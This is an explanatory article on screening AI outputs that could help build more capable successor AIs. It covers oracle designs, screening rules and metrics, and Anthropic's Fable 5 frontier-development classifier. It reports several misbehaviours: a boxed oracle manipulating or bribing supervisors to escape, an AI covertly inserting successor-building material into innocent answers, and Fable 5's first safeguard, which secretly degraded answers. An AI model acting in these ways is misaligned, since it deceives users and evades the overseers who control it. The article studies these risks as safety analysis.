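# Screening AI outputs for content that would build capable successor systems

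## What is a successor system, and how could an AI's output help to build one?

A successor system is a new AI that someone builds wholly or partly from the outputs of another AI. Successors raise a safety problem when they are more general or more capable than their source. Developers sometimes deliberately limit the source AI's subject, knowledge or freedom to act, and it can then look safe simply because it cannot do much. But what it writes may still be a working part of another AI that has no such limits.

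One possible defence is a screen, meaning any check that people or software use to decide whether to release an output. How well a screen could work depends on what the dangerous material looks like and how it gets into an answer.

### The oracle and its answers

The classic restricted system is the "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute examined the idea in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). The design is attractive because the machine has no robot arms and no internet connection. It sits in a "box" and sends out text through a single channel, and people decide what to do with the text.

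*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out that even an AI in a perfect box can affect the world through its answers. It might trick or bribe its supervisors into letting it out. The paper mentions informal role-playing games in which one person played the oracle and another the supervisor, and the "oracle" talked its way out surprisingly often. The paper's formal model assumes the worst case, in which the oracle maximises a reward and can choose any possible output. At least one output, labelled e, eventually leads to the oracle's release, which gives it the maximum reward. Any intelligent oracle in that position will output e, whatever the question.

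One of their two remedies removes the incentive. (The other restricts the oracle to a fixed list of safe answers.) A "counterfactual oracle" shuts down as soon as it has answered, before anybody reads the answer, and it usually gets no reward at all. Occasionally, at random, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens in the world, and pays the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

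$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule that pays best, on average, for an honest estimate. The term $I_E$ equals 1 when the answer stays hidden and 0 when people get to read it. Manipulating a reader therefore earns nothing, because the oracle collects a reward only when there is no reader.

This design removes the oracle's reason to escape its box, but people can still put its honest answers to use while it stays there. Suppose a user asks the counterfactual oracle how many errors a language model will make after training with a particular group of settings. The question suits the design because it is precise and a machine can check the answer by running the training. Armstrong and O'Rourke also note that the design sets no limit on how much data the oracle may output. The user could therefore ask about five thousand groups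 of settings and keep the best one, which would otherwise have taken thousands of expensive experiments to find.

Even a very short answer can be valuable in this way. As an example, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking the oracle with the fixed list which of several research projects is most likely to succeed, and they include machine learning among the possible topics. The reply is a single item that the supervisors approved in advance, but it could be extremely useful to an AI laboratory.

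The limits on an AI system do not carry over to a model built with its output. A coding assistant with no knowledge of biology can write a training program, and a model trained with that program will learn whatever biology is in the data its owner supplies.

### What goes into a model

An AI's output could help to build a successor system by supplying any of four kinds of material: code, model architectures, training recipes and datasets. A modern language model is essentially a huge collection of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the model predicts its data well. Each kind of material is used at a different point in that process.

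A model's architecture specifies which operations the model performs on its input, in what order, and how many weights each operation uses. It may take only a few hundred lines of code to write, and changing a handful of those lines can alter how much a model learns from the same data.

Building a successor system requires code that cleans the data, spreads the training over thousands of chips, keeps the run going when some chips fail, and measures the result. Most of this is ordinary software engineering. Some of the code, such as the low-level routines that multiply matrices on a chip, determines how much training a given budget will buy.

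A training recipe is the full set of choices for a training run: the data mix, the objective (the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes), the schedule, the scale and the settings. Engineers measure a run's computation in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. A rule of thumb is six FLOP per weight for every token, or word fragment, in the training data, so a model with 10 billion weights and a trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The important part of a recipe can fit on a page, yet a recipe that reaches the same quality with half the computation is worth as much to someone short of chips as doubling their hardware.

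Datasets supply what the model learns. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of data, can use trillions of tokens, so a single AI answer could supply only a tiny fraction of the data. Later stages use far smaller sets of worked examples and graded problems, and one AI's outputs can be used directly as training data for another. Distillation is training one model on another's outputs so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. Distilling from a model with narrow abilities mostly passes on narrow abilities. Training code and recipes don't have this limit, because what the new model learns doesn't depend on what the author of the code knew.

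None of the four supplies chips or electricity. Even an excellent recipe will not let someone with one desktop computer build a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day). Such material is most dangerous in the hands of people who already have, or can rent, a lot of computing power.

### Three routes

The most direct way is for a user to ask for training code or a training recipe, openly or under some pretext, and for the system to provide it. Any bad intent is the user's. Screening can cover the question as well as the answer, and a company can review the account's other requests.

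In insertion, the user asks for something unrelated, such as a program to schedule hospital appointments, and the system adds material to the answer that would help to build another AI. Armstrong and O'Rourke's escape-seeking oracle is an extreme example of a system with a motive to do this, since an unboxed successor that shared its goals would serve much the same purpose as escaping. The screen can't detect insertion from the question, which is innocent. The user may pass the material on unknowingly, and the system may write code that the reviewer can't understand. The system may also be able to spread the material across several answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that an oracle whose reward depends on a whole series of questions might give answers that are each safe alone but dangerous in combination.

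Insertion is limited because the material does nothing until somebody runs it or trains on it. That limit offers less protection the more often people run AI-written code without reading it.

The third route involves no bad intention. A mathematician asks for a faster way to multiply large matrices, a chip designer for a layout that moves data with less energy, and a freight company for a better way to minimise a cost that depends on millions of variables. Good answers to all three could speed up AI training if someone else reads the published results and uses them. Training consists largely of matrix multiplication, runs on chips that use much of their time and energy moving data, and is itself a minimisation over billions of variables. A screen that blocked such answers would have to block a fair amount of useful mathematics and engineering.

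Because a different party holds the intent on each route, a measure that works on one can be useless on another. For example, closing suspicious accounts may discourage some requests, but it does nothing to stop a system from slipping material into its answers to honest customers.

### Scoring a screen

Software screens usually rely on a classifier, a model that assigns a text or an exchange to a category, such as allowed or blocked. Suppose a restricted system gives 10,020 answers in a day. Twenty of them would help someone build a dangerous successor, and the rest are legitimate. The classifier blocks 16 of the 20 and, by mistake, 100 of the legitimate answers.

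| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of the truly dangerous outputs that the screen catches | 16 of 20, or 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of the legitimate outputs that the screen blocks | 100 of 10,000, or 1% |
| Precision | Share of the blocked outputs that were truly dangerous | 16 of 116, or about 14% |

A false positive is a harmless answer that the classifier blocks by mistake, as it did 100 times here. Even with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, about six out of every seven blocked answers were harmless, because only 20 of all the answers were dangerous. If 200 had been dangerous, the same classifier would have caught 160 of them, still with 100 mistakes, and precision would have risen to about 62%. Precision measured on a test set that is half dangerous material is therefore a poor guide to precision in ordinary use.

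The example also assumes that someone knows which 20 answers are dangerous. Identifying them is often the hard part with machine-learning material, because so much of it is dual-use, meaning it helps with both legitimate work and the work the screen is meant to prevent. A program that removes duplicate pages from a few billion web documents is equally useful to a search engine company, a linguist and a team preparing to train a large model, and the code may be identical in all three cases.

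### Why the question is practical in 2026

Armstrong and O'Rourke wrote about hypothetical machines. By late 2026 there was direct evidence that AI outputs help to build better AI, most of it from one company.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, using internal data and interviews with roughly 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis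 includes models from other laboratories. According to Lorica, METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR could confidently rule out growth in training compute as the explanation, but was less sure about "messy" work that no machine can grade. METR also understood that AI could not yet do major work entirely on its own in the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could come soon. This suggests that people are building models faster with a great deal of AI help, a case covered by the word "partly" in the definition of a successor.

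Five days later, in a securities filing on November 10, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety framework. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold is met when two years' worth of progress at the baseline rate arrives in one year and automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of that doubling. The policy counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects. Anthropic based its declaration on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

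METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Zinner writes that, by METR's calculation, the private version of Anthropic's August risk report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards the view that the models had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

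All this evidence concerns Anthropic's own staff, who use very capable models with the company's approval and have enormous computing power. We can infer little from it about how much a deliberately restricted system could reveal, or what an outsider could do with that information. But the evidence does make it hard to maintain the older doubt about whether AI outputs are good enough to matter in building the next model.

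Anthropic also screened the assessment itself. It had the right to redact non-public information from METR's text, and used it to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic was looking for material that would help others build a more capable AI, much as its automated screen now does with customers' requests about building frontier models. Conditions were nearly ideal, because the redactors had a single document, written by a cooperative author, about their own company's work. They still removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

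## What would a screen have to recognise?

When Anthropic removed details from METR's text, it was worried about specific readers, namely other AI developers with chips, data and staff of their own. A screen on an AI's everyday answers has to work without information about who is reading. Whether an answer contains what someone would need to build a more capable system depends as much on the reader's computing power, data and what they could have looked up anyway as on the text itself.

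### One program, two models

The rule of thumb for training compute shows how much the reader's resources matter:

$C = 6ND$

C is the number of FLOP, N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) explains where the six comes from. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The formula leaves out the operations used to compare tokens with each other, which are relatively few unless the texts are very long.

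Training a model with 124 million weights on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × (1.24 × 10⁸) × 10¹⁰, or about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Training one with 1 trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about 16 million times as much.

The small model is the smallest in the GPT-2 series, which OpenAI released in 2019. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes a program of about 4,000 lines by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains it on a single server with eight chips. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the same run takes about 45 minutes on eight newer chips. At that speed, the larger run would take the same machine about 1,400 years.

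The model code can be nearly the same for a small model and a much larger one. Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, thought OpenAI had changed almost nothing about the model between GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-3, except to double the length of text it could take in at once. In Karpathy's later program, nanochat, the user makes the model bigger by raising one number, its depth. According to the documentation on Mintlify, the program then adjusts the batch size (the amount of data it processes between weight updates) to suit.

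The data is no more revealing. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28*, Thomas (2025) downloaded a 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb, a public collection of web text, in about 20 minutes on slow wifi. The full collection has 18.5 trillion tokens, nearly enough for the large run. So a reviewer who sees only the model code and the download script can't tell a hobby project from an attempt at a frontier model.

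A reviewer who sees the code beyond the model's architecture can often recognise a frontier project. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up 2 terabytes, about three times the memory of a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips, and training needs several times more for its working values. Finishing the trillion-weight run in three months would take roughly 5,500 such servers, even if they lost no time waiting for each other. The code therefore has to split the model between machines, move partial results around and recover when a machine fails. A model with 124 million weights needs none of this. This distributed infrastructure is therefore a better sign of a frontier project than the architecture is, and Anthropic, which screens by topic, includes it in its list of topics.

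Distributed infrastructure is still an imperfect sign. Large physics simulations also run across thousands of chips, and open-source libraries already contain much of the code, so a user may need help with only a few settings. A bigger problem is that a method for improving huge training runs can begin on one small machine. For example, a reviewer looking for distributed infrastructure would have had no reason to stop Muon, an optimiser (the part of a training program that turns measured errors into changes to the weights). According to a post by varunneal, Muon came out of a public contest to train a model of GPT-2's type as fast as possible, and the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5 then adopted it.

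### Four possible rules

To block anything, a screen needs a rule that its reviewers or classifiers can apply. The rule could be based on the answer's topic, the capability gain measured when someone tries the answer, the user's purpose, or the scale of the training run.

| Rule | What it blocks | What it misses | What it wrongly catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Answers on listed subjects, such as pretraining | A useful method that comes up under another subject | A student's question about how pretraining works |
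| Measured gain | Methods that make a test model better or cheaper by more than a set amount | Methods that pay off only in runs larger than the test | A cheaper way to train a small medical model |
| Purpose | Help for people who mean to build a dangerous successor | People who lie, and material that the system inserts unasked | Honest users who explain their project badly |
| Scale | Help with runs above a set number of FLOP | Small experiments whose results carry over to large runs | A very large model with a narrow use, such as forecasting the weather |

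A topic rule is the only one of the four that a reviewer can apply using the text alone, so applying it takes little time or effort. The only hard part is choosing the topics, because a short list leaves out the mathematics and chip engineering that also speed up training, while a list long enough to cover them blocks much of both fields.

Measured gain comes closest to what people are worried about, and it can be defined exactly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses the "compute-equivalent gain". If an old method needs C FLOP to reach a certain quality and a new method needs C/f(C) FLOP, the new method's gain is f(C), so a gain of 2 means half the computation. To measure this, a screen would have to choose an old method and a value of C, then train both models. Even the small run above takes most of an hour, which is a long time for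 a customer to wait. Reviewers could guess the gain instead, if people can predict it at all.

Scale matters too, because f depends on C. A method that has little effect in a small test can have a large effect in a much larger run.

A purpose rule can distinguish the linguist from the frontier team when both ask for the same program to remove duplicate web pages. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, includes user verification and tiered access among the measures companies use. Checking who somebody is and where they work is more reliable than asking what they want the code for. However, it does not protect against insertion, or against a third person who uses a mathematician's published result.

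Scale has the advantage of being a number, and it is already used in law. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the EU generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, audio, images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, a model may count as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The small run in the example uses about 1/13,000 of the lower threshold, and the large run uses 12 times the higher one.

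These thresholds apply to a company's model, and the company can count its own FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) include an annex on training compute. But a screen has only a request and an answer to go on, and the user can leave the size of the run blank and fill it in later. Even a reviewer who knows the model's parameter count (N) can't calculate its training compute (C) without knowing the amount of training data (D). *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that C = 6ND lets a developer trade parameters against data within the same compute budget.

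A screen could combine the rules, but its designers would have to choose which mistakes to accept. If it blocks an answer only when both topic and purpose look bad, the student gets an answer, but so does anyone with a plausible cover story. If it blocks an answer when either looks bad, a cover story no longer works on the listed topics, but the student is refused too.

### The transformer, a paper about translation

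The transformer, the architecture that nearly all of today's language models use, is probably their most important published ingredient. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) presented it as work on machine translation.

Most of the leading translation systems of the time were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. Each step has to wait for the one before. The transformer compares all the tokens with each other at once:

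$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$

Q, K and V are tables of numbers that the model computes from the tokens, with one row per token. Multiplying Q by K gives a score for how relevant each token is to every other. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and the result is an average of the rows of V, weighted by those shares. ($d_k$ is the length of a row of K.) Chips can do these matrix multiplications for a whole sentence in parallel.

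If an AI had produced this design early in 2017 in answer to a question about translation, a screen would have had to decide whether to release it.

A screen based on training computation would have failed badly. The largest model in "Attention Is All You Need" took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, or three and a half days on one machine with eight chips. This computation is more than 4,000 times below the EU's lower threshold. For English to French, every earlier system whose training computation the paper lists had used at least four times as much, and one had used about fifty times as much. A threshold set between the transformer and these systems would have blocked the older, weaker methods and let through the transformer, which was the method that mattered.

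The purpose was innocent, and there is no reason to think the researchers were hiding anything. A very suspicious reviewer might have noticed two hints that the design was more general. Vaswani and colleagues also tested it on the grammatical analysis of English, where it did well with little tuning, and planned to extend it to images, audio and video. But researchers often try a new network on a second task and end their papers with ambitious plans.

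Whether a topic rule blocked the transformer would have depended on the rule's wording. The transformer was presented as a translation system, so it would have passed if the list had said "large language models". If the list had said "new neural network architectures", the screen would have blocked it along with that year's other new designs, few of which were nearly as influential.

Measured gain works best here because the improvement was large and easy to see. On the standard English-to-German test, the big transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. That was more than two points above any earlier system. A smaller version also beat all the earlier systems, using about one twenty-third as much computation as the best of them. A reviewer with these figures would have known that this was an excellent translation system.

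They would not have known how useful it was for anything else, and a small experiment would have led them to underestimate it. Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers and small LSTMs (a widely used type of recurrent network) to predict text. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of quality, 29 times less to reach a higher level, and an estimated 77 or so times less at the largest computing budgets of 2017. A screen that blocked any method with more than a tenfold gain would have released the transformer if it was tested at the modest level and blocked it if it was tested at the higher one.

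The value of a new design is hard to measure even years later. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) equates the transformer with nearly two years of the whole field's progress, but notes that this may be too low because the design also made it easier to use more computation effectively.

### AlphaEvolve, one tool for many problems

People invented the transformer, but AlphaEvolve is an AI system, and it both produced useful mathematics and made AI training faster.

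Google DeepMind's announcement *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a loop in which language models propose changes to a computer program and an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version. The better versions go into a database that the system draws on for the next round. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically supplies the evaluator. The loop works on almost anything that a program can score, so the user's goal is specified in the evaluator.

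Google DeepMind tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49.

Google used the same system, AlphaEvolve, on its own AI. AlphaEvolve found a better way to cut a large matrix multiplication into blocks, which sped up an important routine in the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models, by 23% and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. AlphaEvolve also sped up a widely used routine for computing attention, the formula above, by up to 32.5%, and removed unnecessary bits from a matrix multiplication circuit in a forthcoming Google chip.

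A topic rule cannot easily separate these results, because so many of them are about multiplying matrices. The 48-multiplication result is of little direct use in training, which works with real numbers on chips built around the ordinary method. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) is even further from practice. It concerns ω, the power of n at which the work of multiplying two n × n matrices must grow, and the methods that give the best known bounds on ω are too slow for matrices of any practical size. A screen that listed "faster matrix multiplication" would block both. If it listed only "training language models", a user could still get the result that is useful for training by asking for the fastest way to cut a multiplication of certain dimensions into blocks, without saying what the multiplication is for.

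Percentage gain is no better as a criterion here, because a cut-off would treat small and large runs the same. A 1% saving on the 45-minute run is 27 seconds. On the run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it is 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for about 160,000 complete runs of the small model. Yet a screen that stopped every 1% improvement would stop much of ordinary software engineering.

The customers' purposes vary. A follow-up a year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), lists delivery routes that are 10.4% more efficient and a 30% cut in one type of DNA-reading error. It also lists Klarna, a payments company, which used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. Klarna presumably wanted a better product for its own business, so a purpose rule should allow this use. A measured-gain rule should block it, because such a rule is meant to catch gains like a doubling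 of transformer training speed. Google DeepMind gives no details that would let an outsider judge whether the same changes would help a frontier model.

In July 2026 Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists designing a microchip, planning a delivery network and optimising the training architecture of a large AI model in a single sentence, as examples of the same type of problem, and the software does handle them as the same type.

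Having an evaluator to inspect gives a screen an advantage it lacks with an ordinary chatbot, because a program that rewards shorter training times is much easier to understand than the strange-looking code that scores best. But a user can still hide the purpose by asking only about matrix dimensions, since an evaluator can time a multiplication without referring to the model that will use it.

### What the answer adds

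None of the four rules, in its simple form, accounts for an answer's marginal contribution, which is the difference between what the reader can build with the answer and what they could have built without it, using public sources and their own knowledge.

Companies already reason this way about weapons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of twelve AI developers. Amazon's, for example, covers help towards biological weapons beyond what published research and tools such as internet search provide. For AI research, the policies' thresholds mostly depend on how much of the researchers' work a model can take over. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. A company can use such a threshold to judge when a model has become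 worrying, but not to decide which of the model's answers a reviewer should stop.

The transformer shows how the marginal contribution of an AI's answer changes with time. An AI that explains the attention formula today only saves the user a search, because the formula is in the original paper, public code and many tutorials. At the start of 2017 the same few lines would have contributed a great deal, even though most of the parts were already public. Researchers had been using attention for years, nearly always attached to a recurrent network, and the new step was to remove that network.

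A missing step can be even smaller, such as the formula's division by √d_k. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without it, a large d_k makes the scores so large that the softmax function barely responds to changes, leaving almost no training signal. Earlier work had found that undivided scores did worse than a rival method when d_k was larger. A team that had everything except the division might have given up on the design. One short sentence could supply the missing step, and a screen could not tell that sentence from other remarks about neural networks by its topic or length.

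The value of an improvement also depends on what the reader already has. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from a series of improvements separately and multiplied them, which predicted a 21.7-fold total gain. Used together, the improvements delivered only a 7.9-fold gain. An improvement that helps a team with a basic recipe may therefore add little for a team that already uses similar improvements, and the screen has no information about which team is asking.

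A screen could use part of this idea today, by searching public sources and releasing any answer that closely matches a well-known text. Most students and many engineers would then get their answers. The screen would still have to judge new material, which is the hardest kind because the reviewer has nothing to compare it with and a new idea may not work. Public sources also vary in how widely they are read. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of the contest's recent improvements appear only in its code repository, which anyone can read but few people will. An AI that brings up the right improvement when a user needs it has supplied a missing step, even though the source is public.

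Repeating known methods can also be harmful, because an AI can contribute labour as well as information. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents, built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, that carried out about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. They were working on a version of the contest in which they could change the optimiser, the schedule, the starting weights and some other settings. Their best result reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the 2,990 of the best human entry. A competent engineer could probably have written the code for almost any of those runs, so a reviewer checking them one at a time would have found very little marginal contribution. The agents set their record by doing thousands of runs, which few engineers would have had the patience to do.

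## How does a screen now in use handle requests about building frontier models?

Anthropic has applied a topic rule to its most capable public models since 9 June 2026, when it released the first of them, Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but has extra safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, a document of test results and safety disclosures, lists new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and "accelerating frontier AI development".

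### What it covers and why

The card gives three examples of frontier development: pretraining pipelines (the software that prepares data and feeds it to the model), distributed training infrastructure, and machine-learning chip design. Anthropic says the classifier narrowly targets this work and should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, objects that the same kinds of code appear when a company trains a small model for its own product. The objection is fair for a run on eight or sixteen chips but weaker for one on thousands.

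Anthropic justified the classifier with a concern it had raised four months earlier, in its February *Risk Report* (2026). The report argues that even if Anthropic keeps the direct risks of its own models low, it may be helping other developers build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. It lists three ways this could happen: others could distil Anthropic's models, they could learn its methods through leaks or by studying the models, and Anthropic's commercial success could draw more money and chips into the field.

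That list does not include a customer who asks Claude to write training infrastructure. The original system card gave a separate reason for screening such requests, "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". But the card also described Mythos 5 as not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, so the classifier was largely a precaution.

Anthropic wasn't sure whether faster AI development is bad on balance, and a footnote in the Risk Report gives arguments both ways. Faster development leaves less time to study systems capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, to practise safety measures, and to pass laws. But it may also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It may make advanced AI more likely to come from today's training methods, which Anthropic thinks are less prone to producing dangerous goals than some alternatives. Advanced AI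 might also arrive before chips are as plentiful as they could be, which would limit how suddenly it could advance further.

The company has given two other reasons. Its terms of service already forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. It also cited national security, saying it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their own chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

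These reasons call for different screens. A national-security rule would allow requests from an American rival, while a rule against competitors would allow them from a university laboratory with nothing to sell. Concern about the overall pace of AI applies to every frontier developer, including Anthropic, which uses its best models for its own research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, making this last point. He argued that the leading laboratory was keeping its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more unequal. A classifier that screens by topic can't distinguish between the rival, the university and the foreign chip designer, because all three may send it the same question.

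### From request to fallback

Fable's classifiers are separate AI systems that can stop the main model from responding. Anthropic described them in its launch post as an extension of its earlier classifiers, which it had explained in two papers on "constitutional classifiers", from 2025 and January 2026.

This constitution is a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. A language model turns the list into many example requests and answers, which are used to train the classifier. If the company wants to change what is blocked, it can rewrite the list and generate new examples. In the 2025 design, one classifier read the request and another read the answer as the model wrote it, and could stop it partway. The 2026 design checks the answer together with the conversation around it, because an answer can look harmless when read alone. To save money, it runs a cheap check on every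 exchange, using the main model's internal calculations, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier.

Anthropic developed this method to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Writing a constitution for frontier AI is probably harder, because a list of dangerous substances and techniques can be fairly specific, whereas the text being screened often doesn't show whether a project is a frontier one or an ordinary one.

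The classifiers check a user's request to Fable and everything else the model reads, including files, search results, stored memories and material from connected services. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. An engineer who asks an innocent question about a large folder of code could trigger a block because of a file she hasn't opened.

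Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, describes classifiers blocking an answer either before any output or partway through. This suggests that the classifiers check the answer as well as the request, as constitutional classifiers normally do, although the guide describes the process for all screened subjects together rather than for frontier model requests specifically.

In the Claude apps, a flagged request goes to a less capable model. This is called a fallback. The user sees a notice, the new answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays with that model until the user switches back. The fallback may soon trigger again after that, because the flagged text is still in the conversation. Users can turn the fallback off, and a flagged message then pauses the conversation instead.

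Companies that build products on Claude use its programming interface, or API, which has no fallback unless they set one up. When a request is blocked, the API returns a refusal labelled "frontier_llm" with a short explanation. The company's software can then try another model, or the company can have Anthropic's servers do this automatically. If the block comes while the user is watching the answer appear, the automatic fallback continues from the text already written.

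Anthropic also keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days. One purpose, according to its launch post, is to detect attacks spread over many requests, which a check on a single exchange could miss.

### The hidden version

For about its first day, the safeguard worked differently. According to the original system card passage, which Willison (2026) reproduced in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Fable 5 would not pass these requests to another model, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but less well.

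Anthropic named three methods for weakening the answers. Prompt modification changes the instructions the model receives. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights to change how a much larger model behaves.

Making a model worse without breaking it seems difficult. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with signs of what it called "apparent distress". The released version did not increase those signs compared with the unmodified model.

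Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been large. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic, and all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of them, the safeguard would have weakened 30% of the answers they received. AI developers probably use Claude more than most customers do, so the true share was likely smaller, though still far above 0.03%.

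AI researchers noticed the passage within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage". Goldman notes that the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, and a former employee who thought the limits would hold back medical research.

Late on 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic backed down. It announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, then its next most capable public model, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It published a revised system card on 11 June.

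### Should a screen hide its decisions?

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for originally hiding the safeguard. The company said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to be robust to people probing it. A hidden one could have a narrower target, which let the company release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

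An adversary can learn a little from every notice about where the boundary lies. The designers can widen the boundary so that near misses also trigger the classifier, but this also catches more honest users. A hidden screen gives no such signal, so its designers can draw the boundary tightly.

Secrecy was bound to work badly against the people Anthropic was most worried about. The company had published the policy, so any frontier developer could know about it. These developers also test their training code carefully before spending millions of dollars on a run, so they would have a good chance of noticing poor advice. A student or a small company would be much more likely to trust it.

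The harm also spread well beyond 0.03% of traffic, because users couldn't tell whether any disappointing answer about machine learning was an ordinary mistake or a deliberate one. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* points out that academics who wanted to measure Fable's skill at AI research faced the same problem.

Hidden mistakes are also much harder to correct. mkotlikov argues that a user can recover from a mistaken refusal by going elsewhere, but can't detect a mistaken weakening. Anthropic would also have lost its best source of evidence for the claim that false positives were few, because users can't report errors they don't know about.

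Lambert went further and argued that a model which becomes less intelligent without telling its user is "categorically misaligned". The charge probably stung because the system card lists undermining research inside other AI developers among the ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. In the first version of the card, that section had a footnote about the hidden safeguard. If a company has built a system that makes its models secretly do bad work for another laboratory, it is in an awkward position when it wants to show that they would never do so.

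Making the screen visible has drawbacks for users. Goldman quotes Anthropic's warning that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Anthropic has also started charging API customers for refusals in this category, even when the model has produced no output, to discourage large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused request of 400 tokens costs less than half a cent, while one that includes 500,000 tokens of a company's code costs $5. The charge can therefore be highest for an honest engineer with a large project.

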